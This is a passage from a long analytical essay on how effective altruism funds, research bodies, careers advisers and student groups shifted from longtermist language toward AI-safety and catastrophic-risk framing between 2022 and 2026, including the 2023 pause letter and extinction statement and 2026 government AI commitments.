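Giving What We Can also renamed one of the broad headings under which it recommends charities from "Creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks", and a new Risks and Resilience Fund collected donations for it. Tom Barnes listed this and the Emerging Challenges Fund among several signs of a general shift. He guessed in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* that the changes were "(almost entirely)" due to worries about public relations.

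A Giving What We Can researcher replied on the organisation's behalf that it had chosen the new heading to suit donors whether they cared about future generations or mainly about people alive now, not for public relations. The organisation would still recommend charities that made sense only to a longtermist. The researcher said Zabel's memo had been part of the inspiration. Speaking personally, the researcher found longtermism compelling and was disappointed that organisations were moving away from it.

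The memo predates FTX's collapse, so it is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of Barnes's guess. But choosing a heading because more donors can accept it is still a decision about how to present the work, and it differs from public relations mainly in that nobody has to be hiding anything.

The new heading is also narrower in one respect, since work to improve the values that will guide society in 500 years aims to create a better future but does not obviously reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Townsend acknowledged in the evaluation that the two aims differ, but added that most current work on the long-term future consists of reducing catastrophic risks. That was true of the Longtermism Fund, which had given 96% of its money to work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

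### Why the fund closed

Longview Philanthropy announced in 2026 that it was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund and that the last round of grants would include donations received by 30 September. More than 2,000 people had contributed since 2022, and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million. Longview said that it was better at advising major donors, and that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention to run well.

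The sums involved make this easy to believe. The fund had $1.5 million from 2,171 donors to spend in 2025, roughly 3% of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year, yet it needed its own reports, publicity and donor correspondence. The $1.5 million was about twice what the fund had raised in its whole first year, so donations had not stopped coming in. Interest in AI grew a great deal in between, so the increase can't be credited to the new name. Nothing in the closing announcement suggests that the fund's longtermist past had become a problem.

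Longview also kept its longtermist reasoning. Donors giving more than $100,000 can use its private funds, one of which supports work on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. When Longview advertised the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2025, a commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, worried that the sentience fund would pay people to study whether today's AI systems are conscious instead of how to make the distant future go well. The sentience fund's manager, Zach Freitas-Groff, replied that his goal for the fund was to make the long-term future go well if AI does not take over. He thought the field first needed more researchers, lawyers and engineers, and about half the money was going towards that.

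Freitas-Groff's goal amounts to trajectory change. He publicly gave a longtermist reason for these grants, a year after Good Ventures had refused to fund research on digital minds. Some of the grants might also appeal to someone who thinks AI systems could suffer within a few years.

### Two research bodies

A few months after receiving the fund's $30,000, the General Longtermism team at Rethink Priorities became the Existential Security team. Rethink Priorities (2023) explained that the new name was "slightly more descriptive" and closer to the team's focus on existential risk. Those reasons suggest that only the label changed. The team still described itself as working from "a longtermist outlook", belonged to a Longtermism department, and planned to spend 65% of its time helping people start longtermist projects.

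The team's work was also changing, for reasons it stated separately. In 2022 it had looked for "megaprojects", proposals that could use very large amounts of money and staff, but it moved away from these because of the effect of FTX's collapse on funding. In June 2023, about a month after publishing its new strategy, it decided to help launch only AI projects that year and to drop its planned research on the direction of effective altruism. Most of the best ideas it had found were about AI, and some of these had begun to look more achievable. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, a later public description of the team, presented its work as reducing extreme risks from advanced AI, especially through American policy and the way AI laboratories govern themselves.

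The Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law and AI, changed its subject more thoroughly. According to its entry in the EA Forum's reference pages, the idea came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, and the project aimed to reduce existential risk and promote "the flourishing of future generations". Its founders wanted to know which legal questions were most worth studying, and looked at pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions as well as AI.

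The Legal Priorities Project concluded that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that too few lawyers were studying it carefully. It then dropped its other subjects and became the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* gives LawAI's mission as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law". LawAI has teams for American policy, European law, and more speculative ideas, such as AI systems designed to obey the law.

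LawAI's new name reflected a real change in its work, and its old name had never mentioned longtermism. LawAI's published history leaves out the effective altruism group and future generations, perhaps out of tact, or perhaps because these details aren't useful to a think tank that advises legislators of all parties. The omission is not evidence that the founders narrowed their work to AI for appearances.

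### Bodies that kept the name

Organisations also change their names for ordinary reasons. In March 2020, two and a half years before FTX collapsed, the Foundational Research Institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk and stopped using the brand of its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the institute's name had sounded confusing and grandiose for such a small group. The foundation had handed over its work of organising effective altruists in German-speaking countries, and people could easily mistake it for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The staff left "suffering" out of the new name, although reducing suffering was their purpose, because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity and activism. Many people would have assumed that FTX was the reason if the same changes had happened in 2023.

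The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent "s-risks", futures containing astronomical suffering, mainly by studying how powerful AI systems might come into conflict and how they could cooperate instead. This work would be hard to present as protecting the reader's family from a disaster in the next ten years, so the center had less to gain than most organizations from dropping "long-term" from its name. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) described that year as one of "significant transition" because its executive director, Jesse Clifton, had stepped down in January. The center was still doing research, making grants and building a community of researchers, and wanted to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget.

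The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also kept its name, but little of its work depends on a view about distant generations. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* gives the centre's mission as transforming "global resilience to extreme risks". In September 2025 the centre warned that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI emergency, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and relied too much on voluntary promises from AI companies. In 2024 it received $150,000 from the Emerging Challenges Fund, which had removed "longtermism" from its own name.

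The Long-Term Future Fund is the most useful comparison because it gave to similar causes and never changed its name. According to a Long-Term Future Fund report by Bergal and colleagues, it paid out $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023, about $760,000 a month, and accepted half of the applications it considered in detail. Over the next 11 months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported, it paid out $5.36 million, about $490,000 a month, and accepted 24%. The name may have put off some donors, but a general shortage of money after FTX's Future Fund closed would be enough to explain the drop.

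The Long-Term Future Fund's managers set up the AI Risk Mitigation Fund for donors who were neither effective altruists nor longtermists, such as some people in technology companies. They expected the new fund to put somewhat less weight on whether a catastrophe would kill everyone or only most people. They already had experience funding AI work. ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* records that the Long-Term Future Fund had given over $20 million to it in five years.

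The Long-Term Future Fund, which had kept its longtermist name, then closed in 2026, the same year as the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can had planned in 2023 to split its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head, Caleb Parikh, wrote that many other funders now supported early AI safety work, and that he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do. He also wrote that the grants he was most excited about often created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, so he had begun to limit which grants he would consider.

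EA Funds, the part of the centre that ran the old fund, replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Parikh chose a new name because he thought the old one's reputation belonged to the people who had chosen those grants, and that a new team should earn its own. The old fund could support anything longtermist, though in recent years most of its money had gone to AI. The new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where AI is involved, and its team expects to make few grants on digital sentience or on how good the future could be.

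About $2.8 million of the old fund's remaining money will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Most of it will pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Oliver Habryka where several funders share the work of judging applications. Dustin Moskovitz is among the funders in its first round. Two years earlier, Habryka had complained that Moskovitz's foundation would no longer support Lightcone.

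## The public warnings about AI in 2023

Two warnings about AI in the spring of 2023 reached many more people outside effective altruism than the names of its funds had. Open Philanthropy was still describing half of its work as longtermist at the time. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, called for a pause in training the most advanced AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. Neither text mentions longtermism, effective altruism or future generations, but critics and journalists linked both to longtermism.

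### The call for a pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and reached the press a week later. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

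"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the Future of Life Institute's open letter, focused on systems that already existed or that laboratories were about to build. It said that AI was starting to match people at general tasks, that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", and that even the builders could not reliably control the results. The institute asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization. Propaganda and unemployment are familiar political worries, but replacement by nonhuman minds could mean extinction, though the letter never uses that word.

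The hopeful last paragraph comes closest to longtermism. The institute wrote there that humanity could enjoy "a flourishing future with AI", but it said that "we" would "reap the rewards" during a long "AI summer". Readers could agree with this without ever having thought about the distant future. The footnotes give a better idea of where the argument came from. They cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a report on power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, alongside research on bias and on jobs.

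Two days after the launch, the institute answered questions about the letter in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff had written the letter after consulting the heads of several AI non-profits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

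Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter launched, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed, and neither had come to the subject through effective altruism. But Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also signed, as did the heads of two older AI safety groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Pranksters added false names, including Xi Jinping's, before the institute tightened its checks.

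### The sentence on extinction

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. On 30 May 2023 the center declared in a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories.

The extinction statement had more impressive signatories than the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so it had no trouble with fake ones.

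The sentence contains no argument. The center explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". In their online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to move AI risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without being dismissed as extreme.

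In the press release, Hendrycks said that hardly anyone had worried about pandemics before COVID-19, and that he wanted institutions in place before AI caught the world off guard in the same way. He said countries had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war and could cooperate again. He mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and the center cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. He did not mention descendants or the number of people who might one day live.

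The center's sentence is close to what Neel Nanda had recommended a year earlier, except that Nanda gave probabilities. How much the sentence depends on longtermism depends on how likely extinction is. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 80 million of the people now alive, more than COVID-19 killed, and anyone could agree that this belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. If the chance is one in a million, only a longtermist would give it the same priority. Because the center gave no probability, both longtermists who thought the risk was tiny and other people who thought it was large could sign.

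Hendrycks has also denied being an effective altruist. A forum post, *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, contrasted his denials to journalists, including one to Bloomberg in June 2024, with press reports that the movement had influenced him since his first year at university, that he had taken part in an 80,000 Hours programme, and that he had accepted $13 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX's foundation. The post also complained that the founders of the Future of Life Institute had denied being effective altruists in the same way.

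Taking a movement's money and advice does not make someone a member, and commenters on the post disagreed about what does. One wrote that a person could be an effective altruist without being a strong longtermist, living near San Francisco or rejecting special duties to particular people. Another answered that the label was a social identity, which anyone could decline because they disliked part of the group. This commenter guessed that publicly claiming the label did not help established safety researchers, so those with any serious reservations had no reason to claim it. If so, a researcher could sincerely deny being an effective altruist partly because of the movement's reputation.

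### The charge of longtermism

Within days of the pause letter, Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many of the letter's supporters and organisers were longtermists, and described longtermism as a "techno-utopian philosophy" whose followers mainly hope to colonise space. Émile Torres told the magazine that longtermists had created the problem themselves by promoting human-level AI as humanity's saviour and convincing billionaires to fund companies to build it, and had then panicked at how fast it was going. *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*, an article by academics in The Conversation, also treated the letter as longtermist and called ChatGPT "obviously not a path to superintelligence".

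The most awkward critics for the institute were people it had cited. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper named for their view that language models string together probable words without understanding them. It is the first work cited in the letter's footnotes, as support for the claim that AI "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. But the paper warned that language models would concentrate power, reproduce oppression, pollute the world's information and use too much energy, and Bender pointed out that none of these harms depends on AI being too powerful. The paper did show that AI can do serious harm, so the citation had some basis, but it also argued against the letter's picture of "digital minds".

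Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She and her co-authors published a formal reply on 31 March, as PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the institute's proposals, such as watermarking, but called longtermism a dangerous ideology and said its hypothetical risks distracted from what companies were already doing to workers and the public.

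The institute's finances made the connection to longtermism easy to believe. The Musk Foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and Musk publicly praised *What We Owe the Future* the following summer. These ties are a fair reason to ask whose priorities the letter reflected, but they don't show that its argument depends on longtermism. Someone who has never heard of MacAskill can object to companies racing to build something they cannot control.

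The institute answered the complaint about priorities but not the one about longtermism, and the words "longtermism" and "effective altruism" do not appear in its answers. It replied "Absolutely not" when asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to jobs and pollution. It said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI, among other measures. For readers who thought human-level AI was hype, it gave examples of dangers that did not depend on human-level AI. Researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could propose biochemical weapons instead, and a man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Torres was right that the letter did not mention social justice or harm that OpenAI had already done, so the institute was partly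 making up for an omission.

Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas examined the wider dispute in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023). Some critics trace the whole field of AI safety to "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, the last two being effective altruism and longtermism, and believe that these origins discredit the field. Defenders reply that the acronym lumps together different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe.

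The defenders are right about the argument for the letter, but their reply doesn't address the critics' worry about money and attention. Even that worry has less to do with longtermism than it appears to. Bristow and colleagues observe that the dispute stems partly from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see any money spent on preventing it as wasted, even if the people it is meant to protect are alive today. The two camps also differ in their values. One tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while the other gives priority to people who are already badly treated. Still, they support many of the same regulations.

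Bristow and colleagues also think "long term" is probably the wrong name for the danger, since AI that people cannot control may do serious harm within a decade. Alexander Berger later gave the same reason for renaming Open Philanthropy's portfolio, but Bristow and colleagues had no funder's reputation to protect.

Critics continued to link warnings about AI to longtermism after the letters were published, even though the letters did not mention it. *Longtermism and AI* (2023), an article carried by the Genetic Literacy Project that October, reported critics' view that a "fringe movement" had far too much influence over public debate. It argued that if a machine with the potential to destroy humanity were about to appear, longtermists would have to oppose it regardless of the consequences. Most other people would oppose it too, though perhaps with more regard for the consequences. In *Engaging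 with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch still tied such fears to longtermism and effective altruism, and complained that both attracted "outsized resources" because they suited Silicon Valley's ambitions.

### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

Both warnings came after FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release, so their timing does little to show why their organisers left out longtermism. Their content is better evidence. The pause letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. To show how capable AI had become, the institute cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a study that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in the model, both published in March 2023. It assumed that human-level AI was possible "and sooner than many expected". The institute could have given all of these reasons even without FTX's fraud and collapse.

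The institute had also written this way before. Coyne (2023), in *Using AI to cheat*, notes that it issued a similar warning in 2015, which was also signed by prominent people who were developing AI. That was two years before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" and seven years before the FTX fraud came to light, so the institute had no longtermist slogan to drop.

The need for signatures was another reason, unrelated to FTX, to leave out longtermist arguments. A text meant for hundreds of signatories has to omit whatever they disagree about, and the institute admitted that some of its signatories did not fully agree even with the letter as it stood. A line about trillions of future people would have lost some of the computer scientists and economists, and it is hard to think of anyone who would have signed only because of it. The Center for AI Safety had still more reason to keep its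 statement short, because it wanted chief executives, Chinese professors and pandemic experts on one list.

Some scientists had been alarmed before ChatGPT, however. Russell had published a book about controlling AI in 2019, which the letter cites, and the 2015 warning had support from inside the field. ChatGPT's biggest effect was probably on the audience. In 2021, a recruiter who told people that AI might kill them had to describe a technology that few people had seen. By the spring of 2023, millions of people had used it, and Hinton and the heads of the leading laboratories were willing to warn publicly of the danger. Claire Zabel had expected something like this in her 2022 memo.

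FTX could still have had some influence. After November 2022, an organiser who privately found longtermism convincing had an extra reason to keep quiet about it and a much stronger incentive to deny being an effective altruist. Neither organisation has described its drafting in enough detail to rule this out. But the stigma that the Center for AI Safety mentioned in its preamble was about discussing AI's worst risks, and the center responded by publicly using the word "extinction". An organisation mainly concerned with looking respectable after FTX would probably have chosen a milder word.

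### Official commitments in 2026

Governments had less reason than campaigners to use longtermist arguments, and the main official texts of 2026 appeal to people alive now. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the meeting that produced the accord was meant to address Americans' fears about the technology.

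Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. The signatories wanted to build "a positive future for the American people and the world" and to earn the trust of customers and the public. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board would check that the controls worked.

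"A positive future" could include people who have not been born, but the phrase gives them no special weight. In its 2022 definition of longtermist work, Open Philanthropy wanted a future that was "very long-lasting" as well as positive, and the accord has no equivalent. There is no reason to suppose that the accord's drafters had that definition in mind, and the difference is about what one would expect between a philanthropist's statement of purpose and a politician's.

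The accord also adopted one of the pause letter's proposals, independent outside audits, but not the pause itself. The Future of Life Institute had written in 2023 that society must not leave decisions about powerful AI to "unelected tech leaders". Musk signed that letter and, three years later, the accord, which Trump praised as "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had signed that statement, told reporters at the White House that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

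Other official texts from the same year put more weight on prosperity and security. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens with American talent, investment and growth before turning to national security. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a G20 text from a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September, begins with productivity, factories, small businesses and the workforce. The New Delhi Declaration, from a summit in February, stresses secure systems, voluntary measures by industry and "the public interest". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, contrasted it with the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 signatories agreed at the first summit in the series and which focused much more on safety.

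By 2026 officials had moved some way from the warnings of 2023 by playing down the risk of catastrophe. The warnings had never mentioned future generations, so officials had nothing to play down on that subject. Companies sometimes used stronger language with investors than at the White House. In a prospectus that leaked the same week, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

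## Careers advice and student groups

Careers advisers and student groups ask people for years of work, whereas supporting the public warnings of 2023 took only a signature. The arguments that advisers and groups use on newcomers are therefore better evidence of whether AI safety has separated from longtermism than the names of funds are. By 2026, students at dozens of universities could join an AI safety group without first encountering effective altruism or longtermism, whereas students in 2022 had normally encountered those ideas first.

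### The 2023 working group

In March 2023, four months after FTX collapsed, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy set up a group to discuss whether the effective altruism movement should recruit less in its own name and more in the name of particular causes. He invited three colleagues, including Claire Zabel, who had proposed such a change in her 2022 memo. He also invited two people from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours, and William MacAskill. The group met only twice, partly because its members found it hard to identify disagreements that would affect what anyone did. They then filled in an anonymous survey, which had eight respondents, presumably including Berger.

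They scored each proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 as the neutral answer.

| Proposal | Scores |
|---|---|
| Replace at least one of CEA's three yearly conferences with one on existential risk or AI risk | All between 7 and 9, average 7.9 |
| Shift recruitment from effective altruism towards particular causes | Seven between 6 and 8, one at 3 |
| Avoid big media campaigns about effective altruism | Seven between 6 and 8, one at 4 |
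| Make 80,000 Hours more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk | Five between 6 and 10, one at 5, two between 2 and 4 |
| Run only conferences about particular causes | Three between 6 and 9, five between 1 and 4 |
| Stop running the effective altruism conferences in their current form | All between 1 and 3 |
| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | All between 0 and 3 |

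The group also rated the damage that FTX and related events had done to the movement's brand, on a scale where 5 meant moderate damage and 10 meant catastrophe. The answers ranged from 3 to 6 and averaged 4.5. These ratings are fairly mild for people who had good reason to worry, which makes it less likely that they wanted to change recruitment mainly to escape a ruined reputation.

Six of the eight also agreed that much of the movement's outreach understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. This suggests a motive besides convenience, since recruiting openly for AI safety would also be more honest if they were right.

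The survey shows what a few powerful people thought, half of whom worked for Open Philanthropy. An organiser from the New York group complained that nobody who ran a local group had taken part, and feared that the movement would dismantle organisations that had taken years to build. The respondents had no power as a group to decide anything. CEA did begin exploring a conference on existential risk. Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy expected to spend a larger share of its money on recruiting for particular causes, but it had already been moving in that direction.

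### Student groups

AI safety was already attracting students whom effective altruism did not reach. An early post, *AI safety university groups*, reported that an AI safety reading group could attract dozens of participants, many of whom general outreach for effective altruism would have missed. In 2023 an organiser who had run both kinds of group compared them in *AI safety field building vs EA CB*. At MIT, AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes, with similar publicity. The AI safety programmes attracted about two dozen prize-winners from international competitions and experienced student researchers, while the others attracted very few. The organiser thought the ratio was only slightly lower at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge.

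FTX probably explains little of this gap. The same organiser had expected the scandal to put students off effective altruism, but found that most saw it as a story about how crazy cryptocurrency was. Students who are good at machine learning have a reason to take a course on it even if they have no interest in charity. Graduate students and professors were also easier to interest in a technical subject. And OpenAI had released ChatGPT during that academic year.

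The number of AI safety groups at universities grew from almost none to about 70 within a few years, according to *AI safety university organizing*, which collected the views of organisers from 13 of them in about 2024. Many had started inside effective altruism groups and then become more independent. About 15 organisers voted on how such a group should behave, and some of them split their votes:

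- They agreed by 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risks.
- They rejected, by 8 to 3.5, the claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy".
- They rejected, by 9 to 3.5, the claim that it was fine to hold social events jointly with the campus effective altruism club.
- They agreed by 8 to 0.5 that they should try to work with an AI ethics club if there was one.

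The first vote comes close to defining x-risk-first outreach. The second is uncomfortable, though the organisers may have been objecting to gloom more than to truth. The last two are striking because AI ethics researchers had been among the harshest critics of AI safety in 2023, while effective altruists had founded much of the field. Organisers worried that effective altruism would put off students interested in AI, that AI would put off students interested in effective altruism, and that effective altruism's reputation would affect their own. But they were unsure whether to actively distance themselves from it, because the two clubs often shared organisers and effective altruism motivated some members. One compromise was to hold occasional joint events and otherwise let the two communities develop separately.

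Funding for effective altruism and AI safety student groups also separated. Open Philanthropy had paid organisers of both. It passed its funding for effective altruism groups to CEA and then, according to its announcement, handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that trains people for the field. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) described the replacement programme, which combined money and mentoring for AI safety organisers. A student who wanted to start an AI safety group no longer had to apply to the same programme as someone starting an effective altruism group.

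Kairos raised $50 million in 2026 and decided to expand its work with universities. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. They started a project to find founders at the rest, citing a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named student groups more often than any other influence on their careers.

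Effective altruism was growing overall in 2025. CEA counted 2,943 people at its main conferences that year, up from 2,294 the year before. The number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84 in the groups it supported most closely, and from about 200 to about 275 in a larger support programme. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill put the movement's growth at around 20% a year. CEA's figures count people, not groups, so some groups may still have closed or changed their names. MacAskill said in 2025 that AI safety groups were "often displacing" effective altruism groups on campus, which may be true of particular universities.

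### The decision at 80,000 Hours

On 20 March 2025, Bowerman, who had been in the 2023 working group, announced a larger change on the EA Forum. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours would put its new effort into helping the world handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people (Bowerman 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. It now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also believed that people could still influence the laws and norms around AI before these became fixed, and that it could help more of them do so.

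As a result, 80,000 Hours would do little or no research on careers outside AI and less to build the effective altruism movement. It did not expect to publish new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and jobs in other fields would have to meet a higher standard to appear on its job board. Its old articles on subjects such as factory farming stayed online but were displayed less prominently. Staff judged projects by how much they would make AI go better, not by how closely they were related to AI, so work on pandemics still counted if it would help a world with advanced AI. The organisation's one-on-one advisers had already favoured people interested in AI, so the change affected the podcast and website more.

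Many people get their first advice about these careers from 80,000 Hours. By early 2026, it had advised more than 7,500 people one-to-one, and over 3,000 had reported changing their career plans significantly as a result.

The organisation published the announcement twice, in slightly different words. On the Forum, Bowerman asked whether "EA values" were still important and answered "Yes!" On its own website, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) asked whether its values had changed, answered "No", and called those values "deeply informed by" effective altruism. 80,000 Hours was therefore somewhat quieter about effective altruism in public, which looks like the usual caution about the label in front of outsiders. It was more open about longtermism on one point, as the public version listed "concern for future generations" among the ideas that were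 still useful, where the Forum version had "leverage".

80,000 Hours is more open about its longtermism on other pages. In May 2026, its strategy page still listed among its basic assumptions that improving the prospects of all future generations is one of the most important things people can do. Its page *Longtermism*, still online that September, calls preventing an AI catastrophe a top priority "in large part because of their implications for future generations" ("their" refers to AI and pandemics), although most people alive today would benefit too.

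A newcomer is now more likely to start with an article like Qureshi (2026), written for 80,000 Hours. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that AI could replace human labour in important fields and transform society very quickly, that this could create existential risks, and that too few people are working on them. A reader can follow that argument without any view about people in the distant future. 80,000 Hours hardly changed its stated reasons, but it changed a great deal in how it recruits people and what it works on.

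Some of the strongest objections came from people who cared about AI. One commenter, who worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, thought 80,000 Hours should not commit itself entirely to one cause. He argued that making existential risk the top priority seems to require longtermism, possibly including the kind that pursues tiny chances of enormous benefits, and that effective altruism should give some weight to causes that don't depend on longtermism. He also cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have joined if the movement had ignored their favourite cause. Another commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI project under a new name and keep the old one for general advice, arguing that no small newcomer could replace an adviser with 13 years of experience and a trusted brand.

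A member of staff replied that the website did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was, and that they wanted to be honest about this. Binksmith, a colleague, also hoped that an explicit focus would make the organisation's views clearer to readers, as five of the eight people in the 2023 group had asked. 80,000 Hours did not suggest that FTX influenced the decision, and a forecast about AGI explains it well enough.

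### Allies and hidden aims

Matt Reardon, an effective altruist who writes on Substack, worried that leading people and organisations were treating effective altruism as something that had brought them to AI and that they no longer needed. He called the new strategy perhaps the clearest example of this trend. He accepted that the effective altruism label made alliances harder and that nobody had to advertise it, but he feared what would happen to a group that played down its real aim for years.

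Reardon's argument is roughly that a group worried about human extinction takes a neutral name and works on respectable, less important questions to gain influence, which it plans to use later for its real purpose. Meanwhile it hires people who never shared that purpose, and its founders get used to being praised for other things. When the time comes to pursue the original purpose, the group may have the power to act but no longer much want to. "It's much easier to simply become the mask," Reardon wrote, comparing this to a young idealist who makes one compromise after another in politics and ends up voting for things he once opposed.

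He offered two pieces of evidence. One was a retreat held by a former effective altruism group with a new name, in an account he admitted to fictionalising. Only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian, where he would once have expected 70%, and a talk about earning money to give away was met mostly with polite puzzlement. The other was BlueDot Impact, whose courses many student groups use. A summary of AI risks in its curriculum covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before anything he considered a serious danger. He had also met impressive graduates who seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction.

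The retreat is weak evidence, since people can eat meat and still want to prevent a catastrophe. The BlueDot graduates are better evidence, because a course that leaves people unaware of existential risk has failed at x-risk-first outreach. But gentle introductions can work. An organiser in Buenos Aires, commenting on *AI safety university organizing*, said that their group had not emphasised catastrophe at first and had let the readings bring it up. A physics professor who came to learn about bias in her research found that the subject was much larger and kept attending.

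A reader of Reardon's essay described three ways a group could stop serving its aim. It could keep the aim but go on gathering influence until it was too late to use that influence. Its values could shift a little with each compromise, making the next one seem more acceptable. Or its members could go on seeking status, which comes from reducing existential risk among effective altruists but from other things in Washington. The reader guessed that the last was the most common. Reardon thought all three were happening, though he did not think the field had reached a crisis.

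Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, answered that people always have to aim at something more specific than "the good". That is a fair defence of choosing AI as a goal, and it also shows a weakness in Reardon's example, since 80,000 Hours had made its main aim more visible. Reardon's argument applies better to a think tank that worries about extinction in private but talks to legislators only about smaller problems.

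Other critics thought AI safety had too few allies. The AI news publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, ran two long articles on the subject. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, describes researchers who share funders, offices, friends and partners, and who often publish on their own websites instead of submitting their work for peer review. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years. Although recruits were no longer expected to hold the same beliefs as before, donors close to effective altruism still paid for much of this training.

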